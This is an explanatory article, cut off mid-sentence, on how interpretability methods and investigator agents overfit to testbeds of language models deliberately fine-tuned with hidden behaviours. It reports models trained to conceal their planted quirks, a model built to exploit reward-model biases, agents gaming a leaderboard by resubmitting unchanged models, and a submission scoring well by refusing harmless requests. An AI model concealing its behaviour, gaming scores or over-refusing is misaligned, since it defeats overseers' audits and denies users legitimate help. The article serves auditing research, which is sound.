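# Overfitting interpretability methods and agents to planted-mechanism testbeds

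## What is a planted-mechanism testbed, and what would overfitting to one mean?

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activations as well as its outputs. A planted-mechanism testbed is a collection of models into which researchers have deliberately built a behaviour or internal mechanism, so that they can score an interpretability method on whether it finds what they planted. Many papers call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, but a plainer name is planted target. In much recent work, an investigator agent does the searching instead of a person. This agent is a language model that examines a target with a set of tools and reports its best guesses at the planted behaviour.

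Planted targets take work to build, so researchers reuse them, repeatedly adjusting a method and scoring it on the same set. After many rounds, the method may have become better at explaining models in general. It may also have become fitted to these particular targets, or to the way their makers built them. In that case, a high score is poor evidence that the method will work on a model that learned an unwanted behavior in ordinary training.

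### Why researchers plant the answer

Developers can score an image classifier against photographs that people have labelled, but nobody has labels for the inside of a language model. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for research on circuits, the subnetworks that carry out particular functions. Before trusting a procedure for checking proposed circuits, researchers would want to see whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, but nobody knows the true circuits in the models of interest. Researchers mostly rely instead on causal consistency, which means altering an internal activation and checking whether the proposed circuit correctly predicts the change in output. There are several ways to alter the activation, and they give different results.

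There may not always be a single true circuit to find. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple Boolean functions so that they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. A method can therefore pass every causal test without ruling out other explanations.

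Planting reverses the usual order of work. The researchers choose the answer first and then build a model that contains it.

One kind of testbed consists of small networks with a known circuit. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers can compute, into transformer weights, so each step of the program has a known place in the network. The resulting networks are unusual in that most of their weights and activations are zero and no two features share directions in activation space, whereas features in trained networks are thought to share them. *InterpBench* is a set of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to follow known circuits while keeping the weights more like those of ordinary networks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cautions that findings on Tracr's synthetic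 transformers may not carry over to naturally trained ones.

The other kind is a full-sized language model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further) to carry a hidden behaviour. The builders know what behaviour they intended and what data they trained on, but unlike Tracr's users, they do not know which weights carry the behaviour. A method, or the agent using it, usually succeeds on such a target by naming the behaviour in words. Some testbeds fall between the two kinds, such as *Pando* (2026), whose targets follow planted decision-tree rules.

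For the answer key to be right, the target must really show the behaviour. Builders check this with a behaviour rate, which Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, define for a model M as

r(M) = Pr[ M(x) ∈ Y(x) ], with x drawn from the trigger prompts,

where the trigger prompts are those that ought to bring the behaviour out and Y(x) is the set of outputs that count as showing it on prompt x. They ask for a second rate too, measured on matching prompts with the trigger removed. A model meant to favour one patient group that gives the same answer for every patient has a high behaviour rate and has not learned the bias its makers intended.

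### How a behaviour gets into a language model

The recipe of a planted target is the procedure that produced it: the base model, the training data, the training objective and any training in concealment. Targets with the same or nearly the same recipe form a family.

Most of the recipes discussed here use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes with W + BA. The rank is the shared inner dimension of B and A. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix and a rank of 64, the update has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Since W never changes, removing the adapter restores the original model.

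The training data come in two main forms, both of which *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) defines. Transcript distillation fine-tunes the model on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses generated documents that describe it. Suppose the behaviour is scepticism about AI regulation. A training transcript would show a user asking about a bill and an assistant criticising it. A training document might be a made-up research report stating that this assistant criticises AI bills. Transcripts never have to name the behaviour, but documents that describe it almost inevitably do.

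A fine-tuned target is also well suited to model diffing, which compares one model's internals with another's, usually those of the model it was trained from. The comparison is unusually clean on a planted target because every difference between the two models comes from the planting. An auditor of a deployed model will seldom have such a convenient earlier version to compare it with.

### AuditBench

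*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides the best testbed to use as a running example. It has 56 targets, all fine-tuned from the open model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4. There is also a second set on a smaller model, Qwen 3 14B, which the main results do not use. Each target has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as constant flattery, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in the right context. For example, one target gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

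Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, transcript distillation and synthetic document fine-tuning, both using a rank-64 adapter. Transcript distillation used 6,000 conversations per behaviour, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary chat to keep the model normal elsewhere. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 generated documents per behaviour about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour in PRISM-4.

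Many of the resulting models confessed to their planted behavior when asked. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reported in their March 2026 announcement of the benchmark that, before any concealment training, the transcript-distilled models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and the document-trained ones on about 51%. A model that describes its own defect on request makes a poor test, so the researchers trained the models further to conceal it. An automated pipeline pressed a model for confessions, and another language model rewrote the confessing answers to remove the admission. One version of the training, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), teaches the model to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. In both versions, the researchers trained a second adapter with the first one frozen, then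 summed the two.

The 56 targets combine each of 14 behaviours with two ways of planting it and two kinds of concealment training. The four combinations of planting and concealment training are more similar than this description suggests, because they all use the same base model, persona and adapter rank. The concealment phase also adds 1,000 demonstration transcripts for every target, so even the models trained on documents have seen some demonstrations.

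The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It is told to find a specific behaviour that someone has inserted into PRISM-4, and it is given a list of what does not count, such as ordinary refusals, garbled text or the PRISM-4 persona itself. The agent can always set the target's system prompt and hold conversations of several turns with it. In 12 of the 13 configurations it has one further tool, for example an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The agent keeps a research log and writes one file for each behaviour it suspects. After generating 25,000 tokens, it must cut its list to at most ten candidates.

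A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the agent's final candidates with the true description. It returns a 1 if any candidate "strongly implies the true quirk" and a 0 otherwise. Vague candidates are supposed to fail. Nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if a tenth is right.

Each configuration gets 16 runs on each target, 896 in total, and its overall score is the share of runs that earned a 1. The repeats make the estimate for each target steadier, but there are still only 14 behaviours, each appearing four times.

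The answer key also covers only what the builders meant to plant. When Sheshadri and colleagues searched the agents' transcripts for unintended behaviours, they found that many KTO-trained targets continued past the end of their answers and made up a reply from the user. This happened because of a data bug that put a user's message where an assistant's answer belonged in an average of 11.2% of the KTO training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and reran the experiments. Before the correction, an agent that reported the made-up replies would have been right about the model but received no credit. An agent would also receive no credit for reporting any odd habit that Llama had before the planting, since nobody removed those.

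### The reward-model sycophant

An earlier and more elaborate target model has a hidden objective that links many behaviours. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), which summarises a paper by Marks and colleagues, describes how researchers built it from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Chatbots are trained partly using a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human judgements of answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate, regardless of the dish.

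First they trained the model on generated documents claiming that reward models have all 52 biases. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of them and held out the other 5. The finished model also exploited biases from the held-out 5. The documents' claim that reward models like these behaviours is all that links chocolate in an omelette to the others on the list, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective to do whatever it believed reward models favour. They called this reward-model sycophancy. The model also readily disclosed the objective, so they trained it in parallel never to do so.

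The 5 held-out biases are evidence that the target model was given an objective rather than 47 separate habits. They provide no evidence about whether an interpretability method works on models its designers have not seen. Testing that requires held-out target models.

Changing one step of a training recipe can change what it plants. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the sycophant on Llama 3.3 70B from the same documents, with 46 trained and 5 held-out biases. They replaced the original's reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the better answers alone, and that model exploited the held-out biases less. The same documents and list of biases can therefore produce two models, only one of which clearly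 deserves the label "reward-model sycophant".

### What a score measures, and where it can go wrong

For a method m and any target T that a recipe R could produce, let p(m, T) be the probability that a run of m on T satisfies the judge. The score of m on R is the average of p(m, T) over targets drawn from R. Researchers can't compute this average exactly, because the recipe would work for any behaviour someone might write down, so they estimate it from the few targets they have built.

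What they would like to know is something else, namely how often the method would find a behaviour that nobody planted. Four quantities help to separate the two:

- A is the reported score, the success rate on the targets the designers used while developing the method.
- B is the score on the recipe, that is, the average over new targets built in the same way.
- C is the success rate that the same scoring procedure would give on unplanted behaviours.
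- U is the rate at which the method would correctly identify unplanted behaviours under the conditions of a real audit.

The distance between the reported score and the real aim then splits exactly:

A − U = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − U)

The first difference, A − B, comes from the particular targets. If the designers never tuned anything on them, it is zero on average and varies only by chance. If they did, choices that happen to suit those targets push A above B, which is overfitting to the targets. Designers usually guard against this by comparing versions of a method on development targets and using separate, held-out targets only for the final score. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned AuditBench's tools on 12 of the 56 targets, covering 6 behaviours under both ways of planting, all with SFT concealment.

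The recipe accounts for the second difference, B − C. A method that does well on new targets from the same recipe and badly once the recipe changes has overfitted to the recipe. Wang and colleagues point out that evaluations on planted targets implicitly assume that the targets are representative enough of deployed models for findings to carry over, and this term is the price if they are not. Anthropic reports a good candidate for it. One team auditing the sycophant prompted it with a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at which internal features became active, and by way of those features found the training documents about reward-model biases. At first this looked like the extraction of hidden knowledge. Then the researchers ran an ordinary semantic search over the training data with the same sentence, and it surfaced the incriminating documents equally well.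 That shortcut existed because the recipe had put a small set of documents explaining the whole defect into the training data. (In other cases, such as starting from a chocolate omelette recipe, the features led to the biases and semantic search did not.)

B − C can also be negative. Heavy concealment training might produce targets that are harder to audit than any produced by ordinary training, and the score would then understate how well the method works on ordinary models. Sheshadri and colleagues note that their own targets may instead be easier to audit than models in which bad behaviour emerges more diffusely, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations.

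The last difference, C − U, comes from the scoring procedure. AuditBench's agent knows there is something to find, gets ten guesses, and is scored by a judge that has a one-sentence description of the true behaviour. In a real audit, nobody can promise that a hidden behaviour exists, and ten guesses of which at most one is right may not be much use to whoever decides whether to release the model. Nobody can measure C directly, because the judge would have no description of an unplanted behaviour to compare the guesses against. How the total divides between recipe and scoring also depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since a lenient judge may matter more for one kind of target than for another.

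An invented example shows why the first two parts need separate tests. A team develops a model-diffing method on 20 targets, each with its own behaviour, all planted through synthetic documents in the same base model. The method takes the average difference in activations between target and base model on unrelated text and lists the words which that difference favours. The training documents mention the subject of the behaviour thousands of times, so suppose that the subject tends to turn up in the list, whatever it is. Let the true success rates be these:

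| Targets and scoring | Success rate | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 development targets | 80% | |
| New behaviours, same recipe | 77% | 3 points (particular targets) |
| Unplanted behaviours, same scoring | 30% | 47 points (recipe) |
| Unplanted behaviours, one guess, no hint that anything is there | 20% | 10 points (scoring procedure) |

The team can measure only the first two rows. Within this recipe, the method does generalise to new behaviours, with a drop of three points, because the new documents repeat their subjects just as the old ones did. That small drop looks like good evidence that the method generalises more broadly, but the held-out test shows only 3 of the 60 points between the reported score and the rate in a real audit.

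To detect more of the overfitting, the team would have to plant the held-out behaviours again in another way, such as transcript distillation. They would also have to match the behaviour rates, so that a weaker behaviour could not explain a lower score. If success then fell from 77% to about 30%, the team would know that the method depends on the documents. If it stayed at 77%, they could rule out that dependence, though both sets of targets would still be narrow fine-tunes of the same base model.

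## How does repeated development raise a score without improving the method?

Suppose a team writes ten versions of an investigator agent that differ only in the wording of their prompts and are all equally good. The team scores each version on the same planted targets and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will almost certainly be higher than the success rate all ten share, because the team has kept the version that happened to suit these targets best. The method hasn't improved, so the excess belongs to A − B, the part of a reported score that comes from the particular targets.

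### The best of several equal versions

Let μ be the success rate that every version would have on new targets from the same recipe. On the development targets, version i scores

X_i = μ + s·Z_i

where s is the standard deviation of the error and the Z_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the team tries k versions, the expected score of the winner is

E[max X_i] = μ + c_k·s, where c_k = E[max(Z_1, …, Z_k)].

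The winner's score is therefore too high by c_k standard deviations on average. c_k is about 1.2 for 5 versions, 1.5 for 10, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. It is at most √(2 ln k), which grows very slowly, and doubling its value for 10 versions takes about 600 versions. A team that tries only a handful of versions still takes on much of the bias that it would get from trying many.

### Fourteen behaviours, not 56 targets

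How much this matters depends on s, and a large number of targets can be misleading about its size. Luck in single runs contributes little to s on a testbed such as AuditBench, where Sheshadri and colleagues gave each configuration 896 runs. Even if every run were an independent coin toss, the standard error would be only 1.7 points. Some behaviours are hard for every version, but they lower all the scores together and so don't affect which version scores highest.

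Selection depends mostly on how well a version fits a particular behaviour. A prompt that tells the agent to raise political topics will help with a target that opposes AI regulation but not with one that flatters its users. More runs on the same targets will not average this out, because the version really is better at finding that behaviour. That advantage doesn't predict how well it will find a different behaviour.

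Take an invented example in which this fit varies from behaviour to behaviour with a standard deviation of 19 points. Over 14 independent behaviours, s is 19/√14, or about 5 points. Someone who treated all 56 AuditBench targets as independent would get 19/√56, or about 2.5 points. But each behaviour appears four times, and a prompt that suits one copy of the regulation sceptic probably suits the other three. The choice between 14 and 56 doubles or halves the expected excess:

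| Versions tried | c_k | Expected excess with 14 independent behaviours | Expected excess with 56 independent targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.8 points | 3.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.7 points | 6.4 points |

The correct value lies between the two columns. If ρ is the correlation in fit between two targets that share a behaviour, the 56 targets are equivalent to 56/(1 + 3ρ) independent ones, which is the effective sample size. It is 14 when ρ is 1, about 22 when ρ is 0.5 and 56 only when ρ is zero. On six behaviours, the number that Sheshadri and colleagues used for tuning, s would be almost 8 points.

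The calculation assumes that the versions are equally good, that their errors are independent, normal and of the same size, and that the team reports the winner's score on the same targets it used for choosing. Real development breaks several of these assumptions, which often shrinks the excess. If the versions differ in true quality, only part of the winner's lead comes from luck. With 20 versions whose true quality varies as much as the noise, the winner scores about 13 points above the average version, and half of that lead comes from higher true quality.

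Similarity between versions reduces the excess further. Suppose the errors of any two versions have correlation r. Each error then has a part shared by all versions, which shifts every score equally, and a part specific to that version. The team can select only on the specific part, which has standard deviation s·√(1 − r). For 20 versions and r = 0.9, the expected excess falls from 9.5 points to 3. Twenty rewordings of one prompt may well be that similar, but twenty different interpretability tools probably are not.

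### When the next version depends on the last score

Everything described so far could happen even if the team wrote all its versions before scoring any of them. But developers usually look at which targets the agent missed, change something and score the agent again.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why such adaptive reuse of a test set is harder to correct for. If an analyst fixes a list of hypotheses in advance, a standard correction can allow for the length of the list. That correction no longer holds once each hypothesis depends on earlier results, because the test set has then influenced what the analyst tests.

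They demonstrated the danger on pure noise. Their simulated analyst had 10,000 training points and 10,000 holdout points, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label unrelated to any of them. The analyst kept attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a small threshold, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout set because the analyst had used that same set to choose the attributes.

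A team editing prompts can do the same thing without noticing. Suppose it tries 20 edits. None of them changes the average score across all behaviours, but their effects on the development targets vary with a standard deviation of one point. Adopting only the best edit adds about 1.9 points to the score. Adopting every edit that seemed to help adds about 8 points, if the effects add up. The combined prompt would keep those 8 points whenever the team re-ran it on the same targets, but would lose them on new ones.

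Learning theory has two well-known remedies, both of which limit what developers can learn from the test set. With Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, developers may study a training set freely but can consult the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each query, such as the accuracy of a new version, the algorithm compares the averages on the two sets. If they differ by less than a noisy threshold, it returns the training value, so the developers learn only that they have not overfitted. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added, and it stops answering after a fixed number of such queries. The total number of queries allowed can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number exposing overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size. On the pure-noise data, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting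 with a threshold of 0.04.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a remedy for machine-learning competition leaderboards. Its algorithm shows a competitor a new score only if that score beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin η. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. Since a score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, the feedback can steer development along relatively few paths, and a standard correction for multiple comparisons can cover them all. For k submissions and n test examples, the worst-case error in the reported best score is of order (log k / n)^(1/3).

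A leaderboard that shows every score precisely can be wrong by an amount of order √(k/n) after k submissions are scored on n labels. Blum and Hardt showed this with an attack. A competitor submits many sets of random labels, keeps the ones that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. In their simulation, the vote scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels behind the leaderboard but stayed near chance on 8,000 labels the leaderboard didn't use.

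Neither remedy can do much with 14 behaviours. Even for versions fixed in advance, under the standard bound that Blum and Hardt start from, the chance that any of k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n), where n is the number of behaviours. By this bound, a team would need about 334 independent behaviours to be 95% sure that 20 scores are all within 10 points of the truth. The bound is a worst case, so fewer might be enough in practice.

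A practical variant of the Ladder uses a margin of one standard error of the difference between two submissions' scores. In the invented example, that margin is about 7 points, so a developer who made a true improvement of 5 points would often see no change. With so few behaviours, a rule strict enough to protect the score also withholds most of the feedback the developer needs.

### Why much-used benchmarks held up better than expected

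The evidence from image benchmarks and competitions is more reassuring than the theory. In 2019, Recht and colleagues closely followed the original procedures to collect new test images for heavily used image-classification benchmarks. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that had done better on the old test sets generally did better on the new ones too. Recht and colleagues attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than to years of reusing the old sets. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that Roelofs and colleagues, also in 2019, found little evidence of substantial overfitting in Kaggle competitions, where entrants had repeatedly scored their models on a public test set.

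Blum and Hardt had seen something similar in the one Kaggle competition they studied. After 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the public leaderboard's errors were generally no larger than chance would produce. More recent evidence is mixed. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* concerns the automated tuning of a model's settings. Choosing settings for their better validation score can lead to worse results on new data. About 60% of the tuning runs showed no such effect, but the rest did.

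The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) offers two partial explanations for the mild results. Competing models often make similar predictions, which is the high-r case above. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements over the previous best, so they ignore the small fluctuations in score that cause much of the overfitting. Blum and Hardt pointed out that analysts who use a holdout set this way are in effect following the Ladder.

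Planted targets lack some of this protection. A test set of 3,600 yes-or-no labels, the size of the public one in Blum and Hardt's competition, has a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The standard error was 5 points in the example with 14 behaviours, so the same number of equally similar versions would produce about six times the excess. The versions may also be less similar. For example, a team might be choosing between an activation oracle and a tool that generates varied prompts, which probably fail on different behaviours. Teams could estimate r from the per-behaviour scores of their successive versions, and publishing it would be useful.

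The shared recipe is a bigger problem. Kaggle's public and private test sets come from the same pool, so agreement between them is evidence about A − B but not about B − C, the part that comes from the recipe. On a planted testbed, a version that exploits a trace of how the targets were built scores higher on every target with that trace. Because this gain is repeatable, selecting versions by score favours it just as it favours general skill.

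Suppose 20 versions differ in general skill, in their ability to exploit the recipe and in their luck with the particular behaviours, and that these three vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner would then score about 16 points above the average version, with skill, recipe and luck each contributing about 5.4 points. A test on new targets from the same recipe would expose only the part due to luck. With unlimited targets from that recipe, luck would no longer contribute, and the winner would lead by about 13 points, of which 6.6 would come from exploiting the recipe. Adding targets from one recipe therefore reduces overfitting to the targets but selects slightly more efficiently for versions that exploit the recipe's traces.

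The fall in accuracy that Recht and colleagues found is a warning that a new test can differ noticeably from the original even when the people building it try to follow the same procedure.

### Choosing the measure as well as the method

Developers also choose how to score a method. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) studies this choice in a common test of explanations for image classifiers. An explanation method marks the pixels that mattered most to a classification. The test replaces those pixels in order of claimed importance and records how quickly the classifier's confidence falls. A faster fall gives a lower score, which supposedly means a better explanation.

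A pixel-replacement test requires choosing how many pixels to replace at a time, what to replace them with and whether to normalise the importance values. Wickstrøm and colleagues took common options from the literature, which gave 18 combinations for each dataset. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, replacing pixels with uniform noise put the saliency method first with a score of 20.2 (lower is better) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) last with 25.2. Blurring the pixels instead put LRP first with 19.3. On a set of chest X-rays, any of the three methods they compared could come first, depending on the settings. On ImageNet, saliency stayed first under every manipulation they reported, though in one case by less than half a point.

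To fix this, they proposed ranking the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and averaging the ranks. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP came out slightly ahead of the third method, KernelSHAP. Saliency came last, although it had led on three of the four datasets under the original settings. The procedure takes a lot of computing, and somebody still has to decide which settings are reasonable.

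A planted target's answer key makes some scoring choices easier to defend, but the team still has to decide how many guesses an agent gets, how long it may search and how strictly the judge reads an answer. Allowing ten guesses instead of one favours a tool that produces many leads over a tool that produces a single good one. A team that tries ten versions under three guess limits and reports the best result has given itself 30 chances rather than ten, though not 30 independent ones. It can avoid the extra chances by fixing the scoring rules before it sees any results.

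### When agents run the development loop

Agents can try many more versions of a method than a person, who may get through a dozen before running out of time or patience. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment that let agents do this. The paper also appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents developed training methods to reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy, but the development loop would look much the same for interpretability methods.

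For each of ten failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour and received scores on three to five benchmarks. It then posted the result to a forum and leaderboard that all five could read. The agents knew the benchmarks' names but never saw the test examples.

In the comparison with human researchers' ideas, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases it upwards. Choosing from 150 methods instead of ten makes this bias only moderately larger, since c_k rises from 1.5 to about 2.65. The agents also tended to converge on similar methods, which reduces the bias. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

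But the search was adaptive by design, because every agent could build on every earlier score. Giving each agent its own Ladder would not fully solve this, because agents that share results are much like one participant with several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

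Some agents discovered the selection effect themselves. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those involved resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model", which accurately describes the formula above. One such re-run reached the top three on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues excluded the flagged methods from their reported results.

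Their held-out tests support the agents' work. For each failure, they held out a benchmark and stored it where the agents' processes could not read it. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten failures. They then used the same benchmark to choose among the leading methods for further testing, so they rightly stopped treating it as a test of the method they chose. Their final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents new scenarios and talks to another over several turns. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

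A method that beats an untrained model does something useful, but its score can still be much too high. On the deception leaderboard, a top rank seems to have carried little more information than a middle one. On Petri's scale, where lower is safer, a method near the middle scored 5.4 and the winner 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. On prompt injection, the method near the middle improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6. Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations, including limits on what their benchmarks can teach and what such small models can learn. The same pattern would appear if the winner was partly lucky, and four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

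The evidence of overfitting is clearest when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it widened the gap by 11.9% and closed 2.0% of it, respectively. Three other teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, improved their scores on that benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

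Noise is unlikely to explain a 70-point gap, since the benchmarks average about 200 examples. The prompt-injection method had probably learned something specific to how that one benchmark poses the problem. This is the counterpart of overfitting to the recipe, and it happened even though the agents had never seen a test example. Using several benchmarks at once made the methods generalise better. The equivalent for interpretability would be to develop on several recipes, rather than on more behaviours from the same recipe.

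Automated development also makes it more likely that nobody notices the mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated research may produce convincing results containing systematic errors that neither people nor agents catch. Its main concern is tasks that are hard to supervise. Chen and colleagues regard their own task as safer because fixed benchmarks measure whether a fix works. Agents developing an interpretability method on planted targets would get no signal when it stopped improving on anything outside the answer key, even though their task looks equally well supervised.

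In a larger experiment, Chen and colleagues let twelve agents spend a week reducing ten kinds of harmful behaviour in a model with 32 billion parameters, using Petri itself as the score. The highest-scoring submission reached 48.0, partly by refusing harmless requests. The best submission that passed the checks reached 21.6, and every submission that scored between the two also refused too much. Chen and colleagues caught this because they had expected it and added a check for excessive refusal before the run began. Anyone who runs agents on a planted testbed would need to know in advance which easy ways to get a high score its construction allows.

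## Which traces of the construction process can a method exploit?

*narrow finetuning is different*, a blog post about the limits of training models on narrow data, describes how one of its writers tried to build an auditing testbed by planting false facts through synthetic documents. The resulting models brought up those facts in conversations only loosely related to them, which made auditing too easy. Two colleagues then decoded the models' internal activations and found signs of the planted facts even before anyone had asked a relevant question.

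The training left a trace its builder did not intend, and developers who choose between methods by score may rely on such a trace without knowing it. How much this matters depends on whether the trace would also exist in a model that learned the behaviour another way.

### A constant shift in the activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) turned the colleagues' observation into a method in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They feed the same text to the original model and the fine-tuned one. At the middle layer, each model represents the token at position j as a vector of activations h_j. For a text x, the method takes the difference

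δ_j(x) = h_j(x) in the fine-tuned model − h_j(x) in the original model.

They compute this difference at each of the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, then average over the passages separately for each position. Averaging over so many unrelated passages nearly cancels the part of each difference that depends on the passage, leaving a shift that the fine-tuning added regardless of the input text.

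Minder and colleagues used three tools to interpret the averaged shift, which is a long list of numbers. The logit lens treats internal activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into predictions of the next word. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words in a fixed pattern, such as "man → man" and "hello → hello", and ends in a placeholder. It replaces the activations at the placeholder with a scaled copy of the shift, and the model's prediction of the next word shows which words the shift resembles. For a model trained on false baking advice, these words included "culinary" and "masterful". Steering adds a scaled copy of the shift to the activations at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated prompt. One target had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. When this model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista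 and a quantum physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

To test whether these clues helped, Minder and colleagues gave them to an investigator agent running on GPT-5. The agent received the decoded words, plus a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 chat prompts. It could then send a limited number of further prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had been for. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. For targets trained on false facts, naming the topic earned a 2, and higher grades required details, such as the oven temperature in the false baking advice. Control agents saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts instead of the clues, and the strongest control could send 50 further prompts.

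| Agent | Further prompts allowed | Targets with a grade of 2 or more | Targets with a grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without them | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The 33 targets were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models trained on bad medical or financial advice and models trained to play a game in which they hint at a secret word. The control agents did well on the word-game models, which openly described the game. Replacing the agent or the grader with another company's model did not clearly change the results.

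The agent with the clues did better without sending any prompts than the control did with 50. But the clues revealed the topic of the training much more reliably than its content. For example, they might show that a model's training had something to do with Russia without showing that the model slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Minder and colleagues have a simple explanation for the shift. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its training loss by making baking words more likely everywhere. No training text is about anything else, so nothing penalises the habit. To test this, they undid the shift while the model was running. With δ̄ as the average shift and P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖² as the projection onto it, they replaced each fine-tuned activation h_ft with

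h_ft − P(h_ft − h_orig).

This restores the original model's activation along one direction and leaves every other direction alone. In all three models they tested, removing the shift made predictions of the fine-tuning documents worse. On ordinary web text it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions, as expected if the shift is a form of overfitting. In the Gemma model it made them slightly worse, by about as much as the same replacement along unrelated directions. (The overfitting here is of a model to its training data. The designers of an interpretability method can then overfit to the result.)

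If the explanation is right, the shift should fade once the training texts no longer share a subject. Minder and colleagues tried their method on the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, which covers almost every subject. Across three models, they found little or no readable trace, except for seven Chinese words at a single position in one model. This is useful evidence, but "chat" is harder to recognise from a list of words than baking. They also looked for a trace of the chat training as a whole, so the test can't rule out a faint trace of a particular behaviour learned during that training. Models fine-tuned on a moderately broad domain fell in between, with weaker but still partly detectable traces. Mixing unrelated text into the training data also weakens the shift, although researchers disagree about how much remains readable.

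The shift carries through to the model's output, so a method can find it without access to activations. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears across these lists.

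Kocher and colleagues applied this method to the Llama replication of the reward-model sycophant, which had been trained to hide its objective. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "decimal", and the researchers could connect tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases. Spanish or multilingual reference text also produced colour words, which match a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. That bias was one of the five held out, so the colour words may come from the documents rather than from behaviour the model learned.

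These matches are easier to make with the list of biases. "Chocolate" is striking to find in a general-purpose assistant, but Kocher and colleagues also count "math", "Tech" and "JavaScript", which could easily match a list of 52 biases about programming, recipes and chemistry by coincidence. An auditor without the list would have a set of topics to investigate, and Kocher and colleagues recommend using the method to find such topics.

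### A dominant direction in the weights

An auditor who has both models can also subtract one set of weights from the other. On AuditBench, the result has a particular structure, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained separate adapters for the behaviour and its concealment and then summed them. The change to each weight matrix is therefore

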